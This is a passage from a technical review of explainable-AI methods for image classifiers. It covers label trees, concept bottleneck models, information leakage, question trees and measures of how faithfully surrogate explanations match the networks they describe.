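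Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, take a similar route and replace the activations with a small number of concepts. Their tool helps to diagnose skin lesions from photographs, with seven possible labels. One version finds eight concepts automatically in the network's activations and leaves them unnamed, while another uses twelve named ones such as "regular pigmentation". In both, a weight-of-evidence model takes the place of the final classifier. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of its cases that the classifier finds:

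| Network | Original | Eight unnamed concepts | Twelve named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 73.1 |
| ResNeXt50 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet152 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 74.1 |

The test set had only 140 photographs and the scores varied by 5 to 8 points between runs, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. Still, a handful of concepts did about as well as the network's full set of activations (2,048 for ResNeXt50). An ordinary Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on the eight concepts scored almost the same, as expected, since the weight-of-evidence model is also a form of naive Bayes. The scores measure correct diagnoses, not agreement with the original network.

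This tool lets the user pick a diagnosis and see the evidence for and against it, compared with the other six together, instead of rejecting labels in sequence. For the photograph with cat at 0.40, a similar display would give cat a total of 0.69, car 0.25, truck 0 and dog −1.85. The reader can see that car is the closest rival, and nobody has to choose an order of rejection. But the display doesn't compare cat directly with car, since it compares each label with a mixture of all the others.

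Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) use the same approach in an experiment on house prices in *Towards the New XAI*, where a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier supplies the evidence for a low, medium or high price. They also suggest that people could adjust the importance of each feature. For example, a doctor who sees that thick hair in a photograph counts strongly towards a diagnosis could set its importance to zero, removing it from the total.

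Other researchers use weight of evidence for different purposes. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023) applies it to programs that infer a person's goal, with the person's series of actions as the evidence. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use it to test explanations rather than produce them. They run LIME or SHAP repeatedly on the same input and measure how strongly the results support a claim about which features matter. For a classifier that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the claim was that sex and ticket class mattered most. For 27 of 50 passengers, every run of LIME supported it. SHAP, which gives nearly the same result each time, supported the claim for 23 passengers and contradicted it for the other 27.

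Conti and colleagues found few uses of weight of evidence in explainable AI. In their survey, only the method of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues narrows down the labels step by step. Conti and colleagues also describe a recent method for images by Parola, Alfeo and Cimino, which measures whether concepts are present in an explanation and weighs them as evidence for a set of predictions. Each rejection step needs evidence for a set of labels, so a similar calculation could in principle supply named reasons for a whole sequence of rejections.

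## Can each rejection be given a reason in words?

Several recent methods are designed to express the reason for a rejection in words, such as "has fur" or "no visible wheels". WordNet names don't give the reason, and weights of evidence for images usually refer to blocks of pixels or unnamed activations.

Many of them build on the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores an image for a list of named concepts and then calculates the label from those scores alone. Early versions needed people to annotate the concepts in the training images. Later ones use CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to turn images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. If a phrase fits an image, their embeddings point in similar directions, so this similarity can serve as the concept's score.

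### A few concepts at each node

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) put a small concept bottleneck at every inner node of a label tree. To build the tree, they average the CLIP embeddings of each label's training photographs and cluster the averages with Ward's method. They then prune the inner nodes that join very similar groups, so the remaining nodes can have more than two branches.

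A language model names the groups and proposes concepts for each label. Every node starts with the concepts of all the labels below it. Wang and Paschke discard concepts that contain a label's name or nearly repeat another concept, and keep the few that best predict the labels in a sparse regression. Each node then calculates

P(child j) = softmax over the children of (s · w_j ÷ T)

where s lists the similarities between the photograph and the node's concepts, w_j holds the learned weights for child j, and T is a learned number that makes the decision sharper when it is small. The model then uses soft traversal, but it also multiplies each label's result by a learned factor b for that label.

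Suppose the root has two concepts, "fur texture" and "side doors", with weights of 5 and −5 for animals and −5 and 5 for vehicles. A photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.28 and 0.18 to these concepts. The animals' score is 5 × 0.28 − 5 × 0.18 = 0.5, and the vehicles' score is −0.5. Dividing by T = 0.25 gives 2 and −2, and the softmax gives animals 0.98. The photograph has a similarity of 0.18 to "side doors" although it shows no doors, because CLIP similarity is a matter of degree and doesn't establish whether something is present. The factor b doesn't belong to any concept, so a label can also be chosen for a reason the path doesn't show.

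In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, "facial markings" and "fur texture" identified a cat as an animal. "Whisker pads" and "pointed ears" then ruled out frogs, birds and deer, and "sensory whiskers" and "rounded facial whisker pads" separated cat from labels such as dog and horse. Dogs and horses have whiskers too, so by Lipton's standard the last step gives a poor reason for rejecting them, even though the explanation reads well.

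Other examples contain more obvious mistakes. The model correctly recognised bowling, but one of its main concepts was "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards. It also correctly recognised the clean and jerk, a weightlifting exercise, using the concept "child-sized cleaning tool". When it mistook a parking meter for a reel, the concepts included "tactical utility belt" and did not help find the cause. The branch probabilities were more useful, because they showed that the model had chosen everyday objects over structures and vehicles by only 0.69 to 0.31.

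The method leaves CLIP unchanged and trains new weights for the nodes. The words therefore explain a newly trained classifier. They don't explain why an existing network predicted cat or how CLIP arrives at its similarities.

### Information leakage

Wang and Paschke compared their trees with LaBo, a flat concept bottleneck model in which every concept can affect every label. They also replaced the concepts in both kinds of model with random combinations of dictionary words, such as "glowing arc monument":

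| Dataset | Labels | CLIP without concepts | Flat model | Tree | Flat, random phrases | Tree, random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77.5% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 62.0% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 101 | 95.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 71.7% | 65.1% | 65.7% | 52.2% | 47.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 75.3% | 69.9% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
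| ImageNet | 1,000 | 73.0% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 69.6% |

The tree matches the flat model's accuracy and uses fewer concepts for each label, about 7 instead of 58 on CIFAR-10. When Wang and Paschke limited both kinds of model to about five concepts per label, the tree kept 90.7% accuracy and a flat model fell to 85.9%. Using concepts at all can lower accuracy, though, and does so by about 10 points on the actions.

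Meaningless phrases work surprisingly well. Each similarity is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the image's CLIP embedding, so with 512 sufficiently different phrases, a linear layer can recover the whole embedding from the similarities and classify the image as if there were no concepts. On ImageNet, the flat model had 1,000 phrases, and random phrases worked practically as well as real ones.

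This is a case of information leakage, in which a model uses a concept's score for more than the concept means. Suppose the score for "wheels" is 0.20 for every cat and 0.22 for every dog. Neither animal has wheels, so the true value of the concept can't distinguish them, but a classifier can still use the score to tell them apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the label by the condition

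I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If cats and dogs are equally common, the score for "wheels" provides 1 bit of information about the label and the true value provides none. Scores can also leak information about other concepts. A low measurement is no guarantee that the concepts explain the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for one model, because that model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

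Wang and Paschke argue that the tree reduces leakage because each node has only a few concepts. Their results support this, but the benefit seems to come from the small number of phrases rather than the tree itself. When every node received 64 random phrases, as many as the flat model had, the tree reached 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and the flat model 89.7%. On ImageNet, replacing the tree's real concepts with nonsense lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. The tree's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it relies on the concepts' meanings.

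Leakage also occurs when people have annotated the concepts. The CUB collection has photographs of 200 bird species, and concept models often identify the species more than 70% of the time. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the annotators' concepts alone, and these classifiers were right only 37.5% of the time. They treat this figure as a rough guide, since a single person annotated each photograph and yes-or-no answers omit visible detail. But they also found that models limited to small patches of the image used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail, so an explanation could cite a bird's wing when the model had relied on its head.

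### Reasons for random groups

Wang and Paschke also tested whether the groups matter by clustering the labels at random and then choosing concepts and training weights as usual. Random trees lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100, 3.9 on the actions, 5.4 on the birds and 10.9 on TinyImageNet. Trees built from a linear classifier's weights, as in an NBDT, came closer to the accuracy of the CLIP trees and slightly exceeded it on the birds.

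Sensible groups thus help, especially with 200 labels. But on CIFAR-10, a random tree still reached 90.8% accuracy, about the same as the flat model. Such a tree might group cat with truck and dog with car, and each step on its path would still be explained with concepts. So the groups may be unnatural even when the accuracy is good and the reasons are fluent.

The trees in these experiments had only four inner nodes. A tree with 200 leaves and four inner nodes has 203 branches, or about 50 per node, so a typical step rejects dozens of labels together. More nodes would give smaller steps, but Wang and Paschke found that deeper trees were less accurate when the total number of concepts stayed the same.

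### Affirmation and elimination

A tree of concepts can also supply the reasons for a written explanation. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, use such trees to teach a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, to explain its classifications. Their method prepares an explanation for each training image as follows:

1. It finds concepts that are usual for the image's known label and arranges them in a tree that separates this label from the others.
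2. It keeps the concepts on that label's path that are present in the image. If training images with other labels share them all, an affirmation tree adds further concepts that are present.
3. If some of these rivals still remain, an elimination tree chooses concepts that are absent from the image but common among the rivals.
4. A template turns the chosen concepts into sentences.

One explanation, for a photograph of an ambulance, begins with a description of the vehicle as white, fast-moving, expensive, fitted with a number plate and used for rescuing. Some images of other vehicles must have matched all of this, because the method went on to elimination. The rest of the explanation is that the vehicle is not for engineering and does not run on gasoline, so it is an ambulance.

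The explanation doesn't name the rivals, so a reader can't tell which vehicle the remark about gasoline was meant to reject. A photograph also doesn't show a vehicle's fuel or price, so a model that states them has probably recognised the ambulance first. The explanation of a Laysan albatross is better in this respect. It affirms, among other things, a white breast and a hooked bill, and denies a solid back pattern and a brown under tail, all of which a reader can check.

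Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen2-VL on questions about single concepts and then on the prepared explanations. On eight datasets with annotated concepts, 87.8% of the concept statements in its new explanations were correct on average, compared with 50.8% when they asked the original model to reason step by step. The figure for the birds was 65.0%. The explanations used an average of 8 concepts from lists that averaged 93.

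Statements about absent concepts were correct more often than statements about present ones (87% and 83%). This may be partly because a bird has only a few of the 312 attributes in CUB, so saying that a random attribute is absent would usually be correct. But the elimination tree chooses concepts that similar labels often have, which makes its statements about absence harder to get right.

Average classification accuracy was 82.7% with explanations and 82.0% for the same model fine-tuned without them. The model can therefore classify almost as well without giving reasons, and correct statements about an image don't prove that the prediction depended on them. WISE prepares its training explanations from the known label, so the model learns to justify an answer that was already known. The explanations come from the newly trained model and don't describe the original Qwen2-VL or any other existing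 classifier.

### Asking one question at a time

Words affect the classification more directly when the answers to questions choose the label. In *Decomposing Visual Classification*, Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to draft a tree of questions for each of four datasets, and a person checked and corrected the drafts. The tree for 43 German traffic signs has 65 nodes and a maximum depth of 16. The first question is about the sign's shape. If the sign is a triangle, the next question is whether it has an exclamation mark, then whether it shows a left curve, and so on. Much of the path can thus be a series of "no" answers that each reject a single sign.

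A vision-language model receives the photograph and one question at a time, and its answer determines the next question. This is hard traversal. The table compares it with showing GPT-4o the full list of labels and asking for one:

| Dataset | Labels | Direct prompt | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 66.0% | 50.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 91.5% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.9% | 76.0% |
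| Everyday objects (MSCOCO) | 80 | 69.3% | 44.8% |

Qwen-VL Max, another model in the test, fell even further on the digits, from 94.4% to 29.3%. Newer models would probably answer more of the questions correctly, but hard traversal still couldn't recover from their remaining mistakes.

Elmansoury and colleagues attribute the losses partly to early errors, for example on whether a sign contains a number, and partly to the design of the trees. In one tree, the question about a pedestrian came before the question about a pedestrian with a child, so every sign with a child got the wrong label. Questions about meaning, such as what a sign prohibits, were also answered less accurately than questions about shape. They recommend wide, shallow trees that start with questions about colour and shape.

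They also argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but can't combine it. In their test, GPT-4o answered 98.2% of the traffic-sign questions correctly when it was given the sign's name. But a model given the name "20 kph speed limit" can state the number without looking at the picture. In the actual procedure, the tree combines the answers, so the model doesn't have to. Wrong answers to individual questions and badly designed trees seem enough to explain the losses. Even if each answer independently had a 98.2% chance of being correct, a path of 16 questions would be free of errors only about 75% of the time.

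The words in a question tree describe a new procedure built around an unchanged model. They are real reasons within that procedure, since a different answer would have led to a different branch. But they don't explain what the same model does when someone asks it for the label directly, or why it answered "yes" or "no" to a question in the tree.

### When is an absence a good reason?

The question tree for CIFAR-10 classifies an animal with hooves as a deer if it has visible antlers and as a horse if it doesn't. Antlers are an excellent reason to reject horse, but many deer have none, so their absence is a poor reason to reject deer.

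The weight of evidence measures how strongly the absence of a concept counts against a label. Suppose half of the photographs of deer show antlers and no photographs of horses do. A photograph of a horse is then twice as likely to lack antlers as a photograph of a deer, which gives a weight of ln 2 = 0.69 for horse. On the scale from Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, a weight this small is not worth mentioning. Strong evidence requires a weight above 2.3, so more than 90% of deer photographs would have to show antlers. An absence is therefore a good reason to reject a label only if photographs with that label nearly always show the concept and photographs with the remaining label often don't.

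The concept must also be something we would see if it were there. If a branch hides a bird's legs, the photograph gives no reason to reject a species with yellow legs. CUB's annotators could record that a feature wasn't visible, but in the version that most concept models use, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even when the part is hidden. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time.

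WISE has a related problem with datasets that have no concept annotations. It multiplies the CLIP similarity between an image and a concept by the concept's weight for the image's known label, and treats the concept as present if the product is positive. CLIP similarities are usually positive, so the sign of the product depends mainly on the weight. WISE may therefore treat a concept as absent from a photograph that shows it, because the concept counts against the label.

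*Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) tests whether a concept is necessary for a label in an existing network, meaning that the network never predicts the label without the concept. The method trains a copy of the network's later layers to detect the concept in the network's hidden activations. It then runs a sample of inputs through both and looks for cases where the network predicts the label but the copy doesn't detect the concept. If a network sometimes predicts flu for a patient without fever, fever is not necessary, and its absence doesn't rule out flu. The score is near 1 when there are hardly any such counterexamples and about 0.5 when the concept and the label are unrelated.

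In one test, they wrote "dog" on photographs of dogs and "cat" on photographs of cats, and trained a network on them. The caption "dog" scored 0.98 as a necessary concept for the label dog. When the captions were random words, the method found no clear relationship. They also fit decision trees that predict a network's labels from such concepts, so their method, unlike the others in this section, gives reasons in words for an existing network without changing it. They call the relationships causal, but the score depends only on how often concepts and predictions occur together. Like a weight of evidence, it can therefore be high for a concept that the network ignores.

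Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a stronger relationship, in which a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Suppose the score for Irish setter is 2 × (setter's coat) − 3 × (spaniel's snout). A photograph with the coat and without the snout scores 2, and adding the snout would reduce the score to −1. The missing snout is therefore part of the reason for the prediction. An ordinary saliency map can't show this, because it only marks what is in the photograph. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute maps for "Irish setter" on photographs of other dogs, where a spaniel's snout can appear as evidence against the label.

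They found that networks trained on ImageNet use the absence of concepts, especially to distinguish similar labels. A sentence such as "it is not a spaniel, because it lacks a spaniel's snout" can therefore describe something the network calculates. WISE and the question trees take their absent concepts from annotated images or a language model's general knowledge, and neither tests whether adding the concept would change the prediction.

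## How often do the tree and the network agree?

Adding a spaniel's snout to a photograph tests whether a network uses the reason that an explanation cites. Researchers rarely test trees this strictly. Most report how often the tree is correct, and some report how often it gives the same label as the network. Six measures are in use, and they are easy to confuse:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
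| Accuracy | each model's labels with the true labels |
| Agreement | the tree's label with the network's, input by input |
| Agreement on mistakes | the two labels on inputs that the network gets wrong |
| Path accuracy | the path taken with the path to the true label |
| Stability | the explanation before and after a small change to the input or a rerun of the method |
| Response to interventions | the effect of the same change on the tree and on the network |

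### What accuracy implies about agreement

Thiagarajan and colleagues offered accuracies of 96% and 94% as evidence for TreeView. If the network has the higher one, it makes four mistakes on 100 patches and the tree makes six. How often the two agree depends on where those mistakes fall:

| Second model | Same label as the network | Network's mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that repeats the network's four mistakes and adds two | 98 of 100 | 4 of 4 |
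| Tree whose six mistakes are all on other patches | 90 of 100 | 0 of 4 |
| Classifier that is always right | 96 of 100 | 0 of 4 |

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that the share of inputs on which two models disagree is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. TreeView's accuracies are therefore consistent with any agreement from 90% to 98%.

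The lower end of that range is plausible. If the two models' mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.96 × 0.94 = 90.2% of the patches and both wrong on another 0.2%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives almost the same total, 90.5%, for two independent observers who are each 95% accurate. Real classifiers usually agree more often than this because some of the same inputs are difficult for both, but 90% agreement between two accurate models is not evidence that one imitates the other.

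*Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their mistakes were independent. The result is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for a perfect match.

The correction widens the gap between the heart disease and DNA promoter results for TREPAN, the surrogate tree from 1996. TREPAN agreed with the network on 94.1% of the heart disease inputs and 85.7% of the promoter inputs. We would expect independent models with the same accuracies to agree on 71.9% and 80.5%, so κ is 0.79 for heart disease but only 0.27 for promoters. The promoter tree therefore matched the network little better than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would have.

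Error consistency has two faults of its own. First, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it can never be high for two models with very different accuracies. With TreeView's accuracies, κ can't exceed 0.79 even if the tree repeats every one of the network's mistakes. Second, it treats two different wrong answers as a match, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to correct. If the network labels a patch of window "foliage" and the tree labels it "sky", they count as a match because both are wrong, but the tree's path doesn't explain the network's answer.

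### Agreement on the network's mistakes

In the last row of the table above, a classifier that is always right agrees with the network on 96% of the patches. This is more than many surrogate trees do, yet the classifier can't explain any of the network's mistakes. Overall agreement is high mostly because both models are usually right, so a developer looking for faults should also calculate agreement on the network's mistakes alone.

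Chlenski and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. Across all their yes-or-no questions, the log-odds of Llama 3-8B accounted for 66% of the variation in those of GPT-4o. When they separated the questions by correct answer, the figure fell to 42% for one group and 35% for the other, because much of the match came from both models favoring the correct answer.

Training one model to imitate another doesn't guarantee that the two will agree either. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) examined networks trained on the outputs of other networks, the technique that Frosst and Hinton used for their soft tree. The students' predictions could differ greatly from the teacher's, even when a student was capable of matching the teacher perfectly. In one experiment, adding artificial images to the training data raised agreement but lowered accuracy on the true labels. *Smoothing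 the Black-Box* (2026) reports the opposite for copies of classifiers. In one setting, one type of copy became more accurate but a worse surrogate: its classification error fell by 7.5% on average while its disagreement with the original rose by 3.8%.

### Label trees from thirteen image-text models

*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of untrained label trees. It covers 13 pretrained image-text models: nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and one each of ALIGN and FLAVA. These models can classify a photograph without further training by choosing the label whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's, and the tree is supposed to explain that choice.

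Schwalbe and colleagues represented each label by the average embedding of its training photographs, of written descriptions, or of both. They repeatedly merged the two most similar labels or groups, and gave each new group the average of its two children's embeddings, scaled to length 1. They classified photographs by hard traversal, which means moving at each node to the child whose embedding is more similar to the photograph's. They did not retrain the models to fit the trees.

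With four datasets and three ways of representing the labels, the 13 models gave 156 experiments. The table shows averages, with the spread across models and representations:

| Dataset | Labels | Deepest path | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6 steps | 86.6 ± 8.6 | 82 ± 11 | 94.2 ± 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 21 steps | 63 ± 13 | 35 ± 14 | 55 ± 15 |
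| CUB (birds) | 200 | 25 steps | 49 ± 33 | 22 ± 18 | 37 ± 16 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51 steps | 67.5 ± 8.7 | 18 ± 11 | 26 ± 15 |

The faithfulness score is the tree's accuracy as a percentage of the network's, not the share of photographs on which the two agree. Schwalbe and colleagues adopted the score from Wan and colleagues and call it a proxy. By the rule for error rates, average agreement on CIFAR-10 could be anywhere from 69% to 95%, given the reported accuracies. On ImageNet, it can't be above 51% and could be much lower. TreeView would have a faithfulness score of 98%, though its agreement might be only 90%.

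The score also depends on the true labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using these to test faithfulness. An explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, but the score is a ratio of accuracies, so a tree doesn't score higher for reproducing the network's mistakes.

Even so, the fall from 94 to 26 means that the trees must often disagree with their networks, because they are so much less accurate. The average for ImageNet combines very different results, however. Trees built from photographs scored 38.4, while trees built from descriptions scored 5.6. The scores for birds are harder to interpret, because with descriptions alone the models recognised only 4.4% of the birds and the trees 1%, and the ratio of two such low figures means very little.

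Wan and colleagues' trees also lost accuracy without retraining. By the same ratio, their ResNet18 trees with hard traversal would score 76 on CIFAR-100 and 62 on TinyImageNet.

### Why errors accumulate

As in the question trees, the chance of an error grows with the length of the path. If each decision is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a path of 6 steps is free of errors 89% of the time and a path of 51 steps only 36%. A balanced binary tree for a thousand labels needs about 10 steps, which would be free of errors 82% of the time. The ImageNet trees were far from balanced, so the paths to some labels were much longer than necessary.

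Averaging the embeddings causes many of the individual errors. Suppose embeddings are directions on a flat surface, with cat at 0°, dog at 10°, horse at 38°, car at 75° and truck at 85°. Clustering first joins cat with dog, at 5°, and car with truck, at 80°. Horse then joins the other animals, which puts the group at 21.5°, halfway between 5° and 38°. A photograph at 52° is closest to horse, so the network predicts horse. But at the root of the tree, the photograph is 30.5° from the animals and 28° from the vehicles, so the tree rejects the animals and ends at car.

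Horse is at the edge of its group, far from the average that represents the group at the root. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that the trees make errors partly because sibling groups differ in width, and partly because some labels' photographs form scattered or overlapping clusters.

The researchers had hoped that most wrong turns would come near the end of the path, where a mistake is less serious. To test this, they measured the fraction of the path to the true label that the tree followed before its first wrong turn. They call this soft accuracy, although the traversal is hard, meaning that the tree follows only one branch at each step. For example, a tree that picks the right group of animals for a photograph but confuses cat with dog at the third and last step scores two-thirds.

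The average was 89% on CIFAR-10 but only 39% on ImageNet. Since 18% of the ImageNet photographs reached the right label and scored 100%, the others must have averaged about 26%. So when the tree was wrong, it rejected the true label about a quarter of the way down, on average. Schwalbe and colleagues concluded that late mistakes don't explain the gap between the tree and the network on the larger datasets.

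### What early stopping recovers

Schwalbe and colleagues also let the tree stop at a group of labels, rather than continue to a single one, when even the closest child was an unusually poor match. At each node, they set the threshold for stopping so that about 1% of the similarities in the training data fell below it. When the tree stops early, the explanation ends with several candidates left, as TreeView's did for window and foliage.

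The ideal place to stop is the last node before a wrong turn. If a photograph shows a dog and the full path would end at cat, the tree should stop at the smallest group that contains both. With trees built from photographs, early stopping reduced the average distance to this node, adjusted for the size of the tree, from 0.227 to 0.178 on ImageNet. The distance fell from 0.199 to 0.170 for birds but rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 0.060 to 0.069.

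Early stopping therefore prevents some wrong rejections. It doesn't make the tree agree with the network, because the network still gives a single label and the tree now gives a group of labels. It also didn't bring the tree's answers closer to the truth in SUMO, a general, human-made classification of things. On ImageNet, the average distance was 4.0 links without early stopping and 4.4 with it, a difference that Schwalbe and colleagues don't regard as significant.

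### Does a plausible tree cost accuracy?

Schwalbe and colleagues also measured how plausible the trees were by checking whether their branches follow the hierarchies in SUMO and two similar databases, OpenCyc and YAGO. For example, a branch from animals to canines gets the highest score, and one from canines to horses gets zero.

Across the 156 experiments, plausibility was lower where the network was more accurate (correlations of −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for YAGO and −0.22 for OpenCyc) and where the faithfulness score was higher. Schwalbe and colleagues see a consistent trade-off between separating labels well and grouping them as people would.

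The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they combine four datasets. CIFAR-10 had the highest faithfulness scores, and its trees had the lowest plausibility by YAGO, at about 0.71 out of 1. The ImageNet trees scored between 0.78 and 0.80, and the bird trees between 0.82 and 0.91. Differences in the number and kind of labels could therefore produce much of the correlation, even if there were no trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility on any single dataset. Comparing the models doesn't reveal a trade-off either. The larger SigLIP was the most accurate of the 13 models and had the most plausible trees by both YAGO and SUMO, though by tiny margins.

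The difference between photographs and descriptions is better evidence. Trees built from descriptions were slightly more plausible, by 0.015 on average, but the predictions they were meant to explain were much less accurate, at 52% compared with 74% for photographs.

In another experiment, Schwalbe and colleagues changed the embeddings of four models to fit a different tree, in which two of the CIFAR-10 labels had swapped places. When they represented labels by average photographs, the models' accuracy fell by 9 to 14 points. Forcing a new hierarchy on a model can therefore lower its accuracy. But a tree with, say, automobile and frog swapped is less plausible than the original, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on accuracy of making a tree more sensible.

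### Why plausibility is no test of faithfulness

If the network groups labels differently than people do, a faithful tree will sometimes look wrong. Most people would prefer a tree that groups goose with bald eagle, but Hada and colleagues' tree, which groups goose with lion and white wolf, may better reflect what their network does.

Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness because people can't judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. If they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation.

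They also reject the common practice of judging an explanation by whether it helps people perform a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, and so make better decisions. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

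The danger is greatest when someone relies on the explanation being true. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation. They think this may be the worst case, since an obviously poor explanation would at least put the judge on guard. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

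Without human judgement, researchers have to rely on indirect tests, such as stability and intervention tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests make different assumptions, can lead to different conclusions, and leave open how to evaluate faithfulness.

### Stability and interventions

A method that gives a different tree each time can't be describing a fixed order of rejections in the network. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) fitted a small surrogate tree 100 times on data about breast tumours, and the most common tree appeared in 11 of the runs. Some trees tested the tumour's radius first and others its perimeter. These two measurements carry almost the same information, so a slightly different sample was enough to change the order. A stabilising procedure that could use up to 100,000 inputs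 produced the same tree in 94 runs. *Approximation Trees* (2018) had already warned that a surrogate tree may depend more on the data used to build it than on the model it imitates.

Schwalbe and colleagues' trees were more repeatable, because averaging many photographs removes most of the chance variation. At most, neighbouring labels changed places. But the trees depended heavily on whether the researchers used photographs or descriptions. For the same model, a tree built from photographs and one built from descriptions were on average at least as different as two random trees with a thousand labels.

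Another form of stability concerns small changes to the input. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption behind it, which is that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning and the explanations should also be similar. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report that random noise left 96% of the steps in their cluster paths unchanged, a much better result than for shifted and rotated photographs.

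A good explanation must be stable, but stability doesn't make it relevant. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention patterns, which record how strongly a language model's layers draw on each part of a text. Among open models, one model's patterns typically accounted for 90% of the variation in another's. Yet the patterns explained less than 1% of the variation in how a separate model's answers changed when the researchers deleted a sentence.

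To test relevance directly, we intervene on something the tree treats as decisive and check whether the network's answer changes as the tree predicts. Hada and colleagues ran a test of this kind by changing activations, and it distinguished between two surrogates with similar accuracy.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin thinks no such improvements will make surrogates suitable for serious decisions. A surrogate completely faithful to the network would equal it, so we could use the surrogate alone. Any other surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If a tenth of its explanations are wrong and we can't tell which, she argues, we can't trust any particular explanation, and so we can't trust the network either. Developers also have two models to debug instead of one.

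Cynthia Rudin would rename surrogate explanations "summaries of predictions" and, for important decisions, replace the network with a model that people can read. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A model with three rules about age and past crimes was just as accurate as COMPAS.

We can easily answer part of the objection by running both models on each input and comparing their labels. If the network predicts cat and the tree's path ends at dog, we don't show the path, so the user never sees an explanation that is wrong in this obvious way.

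A match could still be a coincidence, so agreement on similar inputs also matters. Suppose the two models agree on 99% of the easy photographs, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and on 60% of the difficult ones. The overall agreement is about 95%, which is far too optimistic for the difficult photographs, the ones people are most likely to want explained. *ReasonX* avoids this problem for surrogate trees by giving each leaf its own agreement rate.

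Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, prove that a surrogate must choose the same label as the network if none of its scores differs from the network's by more than ε and its first choice leads its second by more than 2ε. Their surrogate isn't a tree, but the argument applies to any model that scores the labels. For example, if the surrogate gives cat 3.0 and dog 1.8, and no score is off by more than 0.5, the network's score for cat is at least 2.5 and its score for dog is at most 2.3. The result is most useful when we know a limit on the error for a whole region of inputs, since for a single input we can compare the labels directly.

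The broader reply to Rudin is that a partial explanation can be useful if we know its limits. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose measuring whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of inputs, rather than requiring strict faithfulness. They add that claims of interpretability by design also need checking, since researchers once considered attention patterns a built-in explanation and later work cast doubt on this. Schwalbe and colleagues likewise defend imperfect surrogates as a way to discover knowledge and find test cases.

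How good this reply is depends on what the explanations are used for. A developer who follows ten leads loses little time if one is false, but a prisoner who is refused parole for a false reason has been wronged, even if the other nine explanations were accurate.

The reply also assumes that we know the error rate, but for most surrogates we know it only for the labels. Comparing the labels, overall or leaf by leaf, would not show that the surrogate in Rudin's example uses race where the original model uses age and criminal record. To estimate how often the reasons are wrong, we would have to change race while keeping age and criminal record fixed, and compare how the two models' predictions change.

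## Does the network itself reject labels in the order the tree shows?

Two label trees for the cat photograph at the beginning reproduced the network's probabilities but rejected the labels in different orders. Every possible label tree fits the probabilities equally well, so evidence for an order has to come from inside the network.

### Every label tree fits the output

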